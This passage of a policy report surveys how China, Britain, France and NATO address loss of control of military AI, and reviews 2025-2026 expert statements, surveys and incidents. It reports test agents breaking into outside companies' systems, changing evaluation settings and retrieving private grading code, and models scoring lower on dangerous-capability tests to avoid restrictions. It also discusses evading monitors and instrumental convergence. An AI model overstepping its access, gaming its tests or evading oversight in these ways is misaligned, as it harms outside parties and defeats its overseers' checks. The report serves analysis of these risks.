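| Do they assess it? | Civilian laboratories test models for extreme risks. No military study is public | No official study is public |
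| Is someone responsible? | Civilian regulators and emergency officials, in general terms | The defence ministry has had an AI department since 2022, but its known task is to develop AI |
| Do they pay for work on it? | Some civilian research. No military budget line is known | None known |
| Do they rehearse it? | No exercise is publicly known | No exercise is publicly known |
| Do they limit themselves? | On nuclear launch, and by a narrow ban on the use of some autonomous weapons | On nuclear launch, although Perimeter complicates the promise |

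China therefore does better than Russia, and it does better at naming the danger than the Pentagon did before 2026. Its civilian officials seem to have listened to scientists, while its armed forces, judging by the public evidence, have ignored them. The PLA may regard loss of control as a job for the Cyberspace Administration, the civilian internet regulator. Or it may be reluctant to dwell on reasons for slowing down while it is trying to catch up with the American military.

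The blanks in the table are weak evidence that a country has no research programme, because neither China nor Russia publishes a defence budget detailed enough to show a small one. Unclassified writing has also become harder to get. In 2023 China's largest academic database, CNKI, cut off many foreign subscribers from part of its collection, so outsiders know more about what Chinese officers thought of AI before ChatGPT's release than after.

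The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. The title of TC260's framework could equally be translated as "AI Security Governance Framework", and a Chinese budget for AI *anquan* might pay for research on misaligned systems, protection against hackers or censorship of chatbots. English readers could therefore overestimate or underestimate Chinese officials' concern about extinction, depending on whether the translation says "safety" or "security". *Shikong*, the word for loss of control in the 2025 framework, is much less ambiguous. If PLA texts used it to describe the PLA's own AI, that would be better evidence of such concern than references to *anquan*.

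## Britain, France, NATO and the international declarations on military AI

British officials, including some in the defence ministry, had been writing about extreme risks from AI for more than three years when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. France and NATO have concentrated on making military AI reliable and lawful, and France also wants it to be independent of foreign suppliers. The international declarations on military AI are closer to the French and NATO approach, although many of the same governments have acknowledged in civilian agreements the danger of losing control of AI.

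### A British promise in 2022

The British government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. Nine months later, and five months before the release of ChatGPT, the Ministry of Defence promised in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) to keep a broad view of the dangers of AI, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". Within about a week, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, researchers at three British centres that study extreme risks, responded in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They welcomed the commitments to safe and responsible use and discussed what the ministry would have to do to keep them.

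After making its promise, the ministry described the dangers of computer chip shortages and of deepfakes that could paralyse national decision-making, but it gave no example of an existential risk. On the next page it wrote that AI "is not itself a threat", because it is a technology that others might exploit. This fits the security formula in which a threat needs a hostile actor, which does not obviously cover a danger that comes from Britain's own software.

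The ministry expected AI-enabled forces to sometimes behave unexpectedly because of hacking, malfunction or interactions between systems, and warned that this could create "spirals of violence and escalation". It wanted to learn from finance, where exchanges automatically halt trading if prices fall too fast. A military version of this safeguard would have to slow the machines down, but the ministry also wanted "machine-speed responses to threats". It described its "immediate challenge" as keeping ethical issues and the policies about them from hindering legitimate development.

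### Forecasts for 2055

The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* is a long-range forecast for people who plan Britain's armed forces. Officers and civilians from five other countries helped produce the seventh edition, *GST 7* (2024), which drew on consultations with more than 10,000 people. Its findings are not official policy.

The forecasters imagined five paths to a new world order. In one, rival governments cooperate because of existential threats: climate change, organised crime, a lethal new pandemic, weapons of mass effect and the disruption of satellites. The list does not include AI. Elsewhere the team warned that a future cyberattack could do damage "of existential proportions", particularly if AI let attackers do more, though a person or government would still have launched it.

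The forecasters also thought that AI able to write its own code or develop itself was "not an implausible development". This is the first step of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The first consequence they suggested was a revolution in computer games, followed by changes in human behaviour and virtual holidays in space.

### The risk register

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to Britain. Officials write a scenario for each acute risk and estimate its likelihood and impact, so that emergency services know what to prepare for. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately covers 26 slower-moving risks, including the effects of AI.

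In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister responsible, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. A chronic risk does not come with a specific emergency to plan for, so nobody has to work out how many data centres to disconnect or who may order it.

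The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, adding seven risks. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new scenarios include attacks on water systems, digital infrastructure and police systems, and some could in theory cause mass casualties.

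Preparing for these attacks would help against an escaped AI too, since engineers have to restore the water supply whoever cut it off. However, an escaped AI might differ from a human attacker by continuing to attack while the engineers worked, and by having no government behind it to threaten or negotiate with.

### A bet on superintelligence

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set the direction for Britain's armed forces under the Labour government, which accepted all 62 recommendations. The reviewers, led by former NATO head Lord Robertson, wanted much greater use of AI and autonomy, a protected fund for AI, and a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors to weapons. Their main concern about AI was that Britain would adopt it too slowly.

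Nine months later, the Ministry of Defence's futures staff made a bolder claim in *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), which is not official policy either. They wrote that superintelligence was "feasible by 2040". They expected the human role to shrink in stages if AI verifiably outperformed people. People would first approve each action, then supervise, then only start the process, and in some circumstances have no part in it.

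The staff sorted possible developments into "good", "probable" and "high impact, low probability" bets. They put the arrival and uneven adoption of superintelligence in the last group, along with general war in space and megacities that become military powers. They advised planners either to develop contingency plans for these bets or to "consciously accept the risk of not doing so". Few military publications give such direct advice about superintelligence.

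But the bet is about some countries having superintelligence when others do not, which is mainly a worry about competition. The staff did not discuss extinction caused by AI. The reasons they gave why people might distrust AI were poisoned data, manipulation and sabotage, all of which involve an enemy. They came closer to the scientists' concerns when they warned that civilian AI agents might do things that look exactly like preparations for an attack. A commander could then respond as if a foreign government had ordered those actions when it had not.

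### The civilian institute and the intelligence services

Most of Britain's work on the risk of losing control of AI takes place outside the defence ministry. The government launched the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is part of the science and technology department and tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes two of its teams. One designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for instance by having an AI monitor flag suspicious actions for people to check. The other funds research on making systems do what people intend. In December 2025 the institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

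When the government renamed the institute, it said the staff would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the defence ministry, and with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ. A worrying test result could therefore reach the armed forces, but what they would do with it is not public.

The clearest warning from the security services came from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. In October 2025 he raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to. MI5 normally looks for hostile actors such as spies and terrorists, but McCallum treated AI as a potential threat even without one, which the defence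 ministry had not done in 2022.

The government also commissioned a RAND study, published in July 2025, of how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. It recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect such an emergency. It also recommended that developers prepare ways to contain a system quickly and rules for raising the alarm, and that governments consider making reports compulsory. None of the main recommendations listed by the House of Lords Library assigns a task to the armed forces.

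This division of labour leaves a gap, because civilian officials have thought hardest about AI that escapes control and military staff about war, but a crisis could easily involve both. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* does not cover military risks. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, includes futures in which AI progress accelerates rapidly and covers the question of whether militarisation will make conflict worse, but it is a civilian exercise for policymakers.

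### France: law and independence

In April 2019 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, promised that France would not let a machine make life-and-death decisions if it acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. Her reasons were mainly legal and moral. French forces must obey the laws of war, and a commander must remain responsible for what they do.

The ministry's ethics committee worked out the details in 2021, accepting weapons with some autonomous functions but rejecting any that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and decide to kill without a commander's control. The rejected category resembles the "evolving" weapon that Chinese diplomats described in 2018. France therefore has a principle against one kind of misaligned system, but it applies only to weapons.

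Independence is the other main theme of French policy. French governments have long wanted their forces to be able to act without American permission, and they do not want a foreign supplier to be able to withdraw or inspect the software those forces depend on. In 2024 the ministry created an agency for defence AI, with a budget of about €300 million a year, and ordered a powerful computer for classified work. The computer is cut off from the internet to protect secrets, but this would also make it harder for a misaligned model to spread.

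France set up its own institute for evaluating AI in early 2025. Unlike the British one, it is steered partly by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, so its work should reach defence officials more directly. But when France hosted the next big AI summit that February, the joint statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain did not sign it.

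### NATO and India

NATO published a summary of its first AI strategy in October 2021 and revised the strategy in July 2024. Members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability means people must be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO also aims to protect its members against malicious use of AI by others.

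The alliance has practical reasons for these priorities. Its members fight together, so an Italian officer may have to rely on a target that an American program found, and a government might refuse to join an operation if it thought an ally's system broke the law. Common testing standards help with both problems. All 32 members must also agree to any strategy, which favours principles they can accept without settling whether superintelligence is possible. France's worry about foreign suppliers evidently did not prevail in 2025, when NATO bought an AI-supported command system from the American company Palantir in about six months, which is very fast for the alliance.

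India's armed forces adopted a framework for trustworthy AI in October 2024. It covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, which are similar to the problems NATO addresses.

### Four declarations on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States proposed a separate Political Declaration at the first summit. None of the resulting documents is legally binding.

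| Document | Date | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 governments, including the United States, China, Britain and France | Russia, which was not invited, and India |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | More than 50 governments by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | China, Russia and India |
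| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 governments, including the United States, Britain and France | China and Russia |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 governments present, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The first three documents do not mention human extinction or superintelligence. Governments that joined the Political Declaration promised careful testing, trained operators, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That ability is the right safeguard for a faulty drone, but it is less useful when operators do not realise in time that they should switch the machine off, a danger Norbert Wiener described in 1960.

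On 1 November 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced in London that about 30 countries had joined the Political Declaration. On the same day, at Bletchley Park, governments including the United States, Britain, France, China and India agreed to a civilian declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Many governments thus named the problem when discussing companies' AI but left it out when discussing their own armies.

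The separation has innocent explanations. Different ministries negotiated the two declarations, and in 2023 the most capable models belonged to companies. But armed forces have since begun to use those companies' models, so the separation makes less sense now.

Support for the REAIM documents fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead. Laboratories face the same problem in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, although the American treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

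### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In 2023 the members told their expert group to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

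In 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence argued in its 2022 strategy that the existing laws of war were the best way to regulate new weapons. It was open to codes of conduct and to new ways of reporting or verifying what countries do.

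Most governments want to go further. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed. Such votes show broad support for rules but cannot oblige the main military powers to accept any.

Even a strict treaty would leave out much of what Hinton and Bengio fear. Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft is about weapons, and an AI agent that copied itself across computer networks would not normally count as one. The negotiators are also very concerned about accountability. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers wrote that "accountability for military effects can never be delegated to a machine". This gives commanders a strong reason to be careful before they switch a system on, but it does nothing to help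 them regain control afterwards.

### How Britain, France and NATO answer the six questions

Britain has come close to naming the permanent loss of control over AI as a risk. The Ministry of Defence referred to existential risks in 2022 without saying what they were, and the head of MI5 spoke of AI that might evade human control, but not of losing control for good. The government also assesses the danger of losing control through the AI Security Institute's tests and the RAND study. Responsibility is clearer among civilians than in the armed forces, since the ministry wrote in 2022 that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The science department pays for research on keeping AI under control, while the new spending proposed in the defence review was for adopting it. The ministry promised in 2022 to use wargames to study the strategic effects of AI, but it is not publicly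 known whether any included an AI system escaping human control.

France and NATO are better prepared for malfunctioning systems than for a permanent loss of control. France has a defence ethics committee and an evaluation institute with links to national security officials, and NATO has a board that develops standards for responsible AI. Neither publishes enough to settle the questions about budgets and exercises, because France classifies much of its military planning and NATO releases only summaries of its AI strategies.

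All three accept some limits on their own conduct. Britain ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement issued with the strategy. France refuses weapons that rewrite their own rules, a narrower limit but easier to test, because engineers can check whether a system can do this. NATO can ask its members to keep an off switch, but the members own most of the weapons, and each decides whether its switch is good enough.

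## What scientists say in 2025 and 2026

NATO's members want to be able to switch off military AI that misbehaves. In October 2025, some of the world's best-known AI scientists asked for a much stronger limit, that nobody build superintelligence until people know how to control it. At the time, nearly all the evidence for their fears came from laboratory experiments. But in the summer of 2026, AI models being tested broke into the computers of real companies. That September, a senior scientist at Anthropic publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

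### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". In a note above the signed text, the institute listed extinction among the dangers of superintelligence, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and risks to national security.

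The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoglu, all three Nobel laureates. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Mullen's signature doesn't commit any armed force, but few people with his experience of military planning have signed such a demand.

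The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One scientist, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. Which reading fits depends on how hard the first condition would be to meet. The statement can be read as a safety rule by someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem in five years, or as a permanent ban by someone who doubts they ever will. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would count them.

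In a poll the institute published the same day, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because a person can want some regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

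A worldwide prohibition would also give intelligence agencies the job of finding out whether a rival was secretly breaking it. The statement has no provisions for inspection or enforcement.

### Two cautious assessments in early 2026

The 2026 edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, is far more cautious than the statement he had signed four months earlier. Bengio and colleagues wrote that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others reject it, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

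To escape control, an AI system would have to carry out long plans without help, deceive people, avoid monitoring and keep running when its operators tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of most of these abilities in laboratories, but no system that could combine them reliably. AI agents, programs that take actions as well as answer questions, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. In one experiment, a model copied onto another computer what researchers had told it were its own code and settings. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power from a real company. "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks", Bengio and colleagues concluded, but they added that preparing for such risks might take a long time.

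They also said that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes all such conclusions less secure. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that it has recognised the test. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed ways of assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that needed more research.

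The Doomsday Clock is a less useful guide to this debate than its fame suggests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that University of Chicago scientists founded in 1945, uses the clock to show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. On 27 January 2026 they moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been, citing nuclear rivalry, climate change, biological threats and AI (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

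On AI, the Bulletin's experts worried about the design of new pathogens, a flood of false information and the use of AI in command systems. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*, they warned that depending heavily on command systems nobody can inspect would be dangerous even with a human in the loop. They urged the United States, Russia and China to agree on guidelines for military AI, above all in nuclear command. They did not discuss a misaligned system escaping control in either text. Military planners already share most of their fears about AI, so a new time on the clock is little evidence of whether scientists expect AI itself to threaten humanity.

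### New surveys with different catastrophes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced some of the highest percentages of 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

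The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, and then assuming that both would take sensible and affordable ones. Without new precautions, the average probability they gave to the worst level was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% for misaligned AI. With new precautions, the average for misaligned AI fell to 9%.

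These are probabilities of catastrophe, which need not involve extinction or even mass death. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, passed the financial threshold in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that their thresholds might not be equivalent, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

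It would also be wrong to combine the figures, because the categories overlap and whatever caused one disaster might well cause another. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warned readers not to draw that conclusion.

Experts in the study rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. The armed forces were not a separate category, so the study cannot show what the experts thought military staffs should do.

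The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold. It regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Panel members answered separately for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

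| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the panel's 1% for 2030 is far below the figures in the Delphi study, largely because the definitions differ. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance of this at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI.

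The 2023 round by Katja Grace and colleagues is the latest large survey of AI researchers with published results on extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the results of a 2024 round as still to come. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on their broader hopes and fears. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and only 9% saw more risks. But the researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before the release of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps.

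Some scientists think surveys should not ask for a probability of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich objected that such questions presuppose the danger they are supposed to measure. The objection has some merit, since a person who has never considered extinction may write down a small number to be polite. But a survey that left the question out could not measure how many researchers take the danger seriously.

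*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses the 2023 survey as its human benchmark because newer answers are lacking. The paper reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models learn from what people write, so their 10% estimate is closer to a summary of the human debate than to an independent opinion.

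### When tests reached real computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI said that five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

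Other companies had similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

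Since the summer's break-ins, a sceptic can no longer reasonably say that researchers produced all the worrying behaviour in artificial situations. The break-ins involved, in a limited form, all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for a loss of control. The agents could get past real defences and cooperate in large numbers, they tended to use that ability in ways their makers did not intend, and their makers accidentally gave them the opportunity.

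The incidents also weaken the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that know most about the danger, yet they failed to contain their models during tests designed to measure it.

The companies had asked the models to hack, and the models went too far with that task. The incidents did not show that AI systems want to escape or that people would be unable to stop them. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. None of the companies described a model that secretly pursued a plan for months, earned money to rent its own computers or survived a serious effort to remove it. Nobody permanently lost control of a model in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

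The agents' behaviour is closest to what Norbert Wiener feared in 1960. A test score is supposed to measure skill, but the agents prioritised learning how the score worked over following the test's rules.

For the armed forces, the break-ins make it more plausible that officers will one day mistake a runaway agent for an enemy attack.

### The September dispute

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. In an online post explaining his decision, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post soon had more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

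This resignation warning became a much larger story than earlier ones because Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with it. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

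Other researchers gave their own estimates over the following days, and the press often treated these as interchangeable. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from Marcus Williams of OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

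| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None, only that AI "could" do it | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Next ten years | None given |
| Christiano | A "meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, after which most people could die | "Very near term" | None given |
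| Hinton | 10% is "a not unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | None given | None given |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None given | None given |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The period each estimate covers matters a great deal. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Hinton's 10% might cover a decade or a century. The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, or about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's minimum is about twenty times that yearly rate, although he counted only extinction.

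Christiano's warning may have been the most significant, even though he gave no probability. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but he said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. He also wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expected them to lose control of it permanently. He did not say how likely it was that the methods would fail to improve. Christiano was then joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to work on reducing the risk, so he evidently thought that was still possible.

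All of these people worry about AI that automates AI research, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to check. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In July 2026, about 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

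### Is it marketing?

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's planned public offering, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Many people therefore saw the post as either a terrible blunder or a deliberate use of fear to advertise the company's products.

Advertising is a poor explanation of this episode, however. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising Anthropic's value. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at its rival OpenAI, also called for the industry to slow down. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which would be an odd thing to tell investors. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that Anthropic pause the share sale until someone had investigated the claims.

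Self-selection is a subtler bias and harder to dismiss. People who think AI could soon become extremely powerful are more likely to work at Anthropic or OpenAI, and people who think it dangerous are more likely to join a safety team. They then work with colleagues who agree with them. There is therefore much better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much of their worry comes from this bias and how much from the unreleased systems they have seen.

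### What the sceptics argue

A top Pentagon official rejected Coxon's warning within days, and several scientists doubt such claims for their own reasons. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, said that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone. RAND reached a similar conclusion in its study of extinction, finding that it would be immensely difficult to bring about. Marcus's doubt applies less well to Christiano's warning about a permanent loss of control, which many people might survive.

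Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company, thinks that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that more data and computing power will not make them as intelligent as people. He also argues that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such desire unless someone built it in. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving the design over many years.

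The first argument has become harder to defend because general-purpose systems built on language models have since proved new mathematical theorems and broken into well-defended networks, both of which require planning. LeCun could still be right that these systems will never run a factory or a household as well as a person can, but an AI system can do harm through a computer without a body.

His point about motives would answer the fear that a machine will seek power for its own sake, but most of the scientists who worry about AI have a different concern, called instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a system has, it is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gets more resources and prevents people from changing the goal. It may therefore resist control without any desire to rule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small example, because they broke into a company's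 computers to help with a test.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps they would worry more if they studied the arguments, or perhaps they did not study them because they already found them implausible. LeCun, however, has heard the arguments many times and remains unconvinced.

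Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed sceptical case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades.

1. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products are separate processes, and the last one is slow.
2. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, power companies and their regulators demand evidence before they trust a new system.
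3. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at less important jobs first, so nobody would give it much power.
4. People can therefore keep control with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, without solving the problem of alignment for every possible machine.

The argument explains why many alarming predictions about earlier technologies were wrong, and it includes practical work that governments can do. Narayanan and Kapoor can also explain the summer's incidents without referring to superintelligence. Anthropic connected a hacking program to the internet by mistake, and better security would have prevented the damage.

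But the third step holds only if a dangerous system can do no harm until someone adopts it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no hospital or power company had adopted them. The step also depends on good behaviour in small jobs predicting good behaviour in large ones, which is less certain if models can recognise tests. The second step applies to cautious institutions, but AI companies in a race may give their own systems control of AI research long before a regulator has seen them.

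Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, because so much of it is secret and armed forces face different pressures. Military planners therefore cannot assume that their conclusion applies to military AI.

### Whose forecasts have held up

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

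Todd is more enthusiastic about AI's prospects than most forecasters, but he acknowledged that his own forecast was too low. He had predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

In April and May 2026, half of the superforecasters surveyed expected AGI by 2047 if it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median was three years earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. Both groups also predicted how long a programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already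 measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

The people who build AI have therefore been better judges of its progress than the professional forecasters, but the institute's own figures show why this doesn't establish that they are right about extinction. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A planner who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If events then persuaded the planner to reverse those odds, the estimate would more than double, to 8.4%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, still far below Irving's 50% or Williams's 70%.

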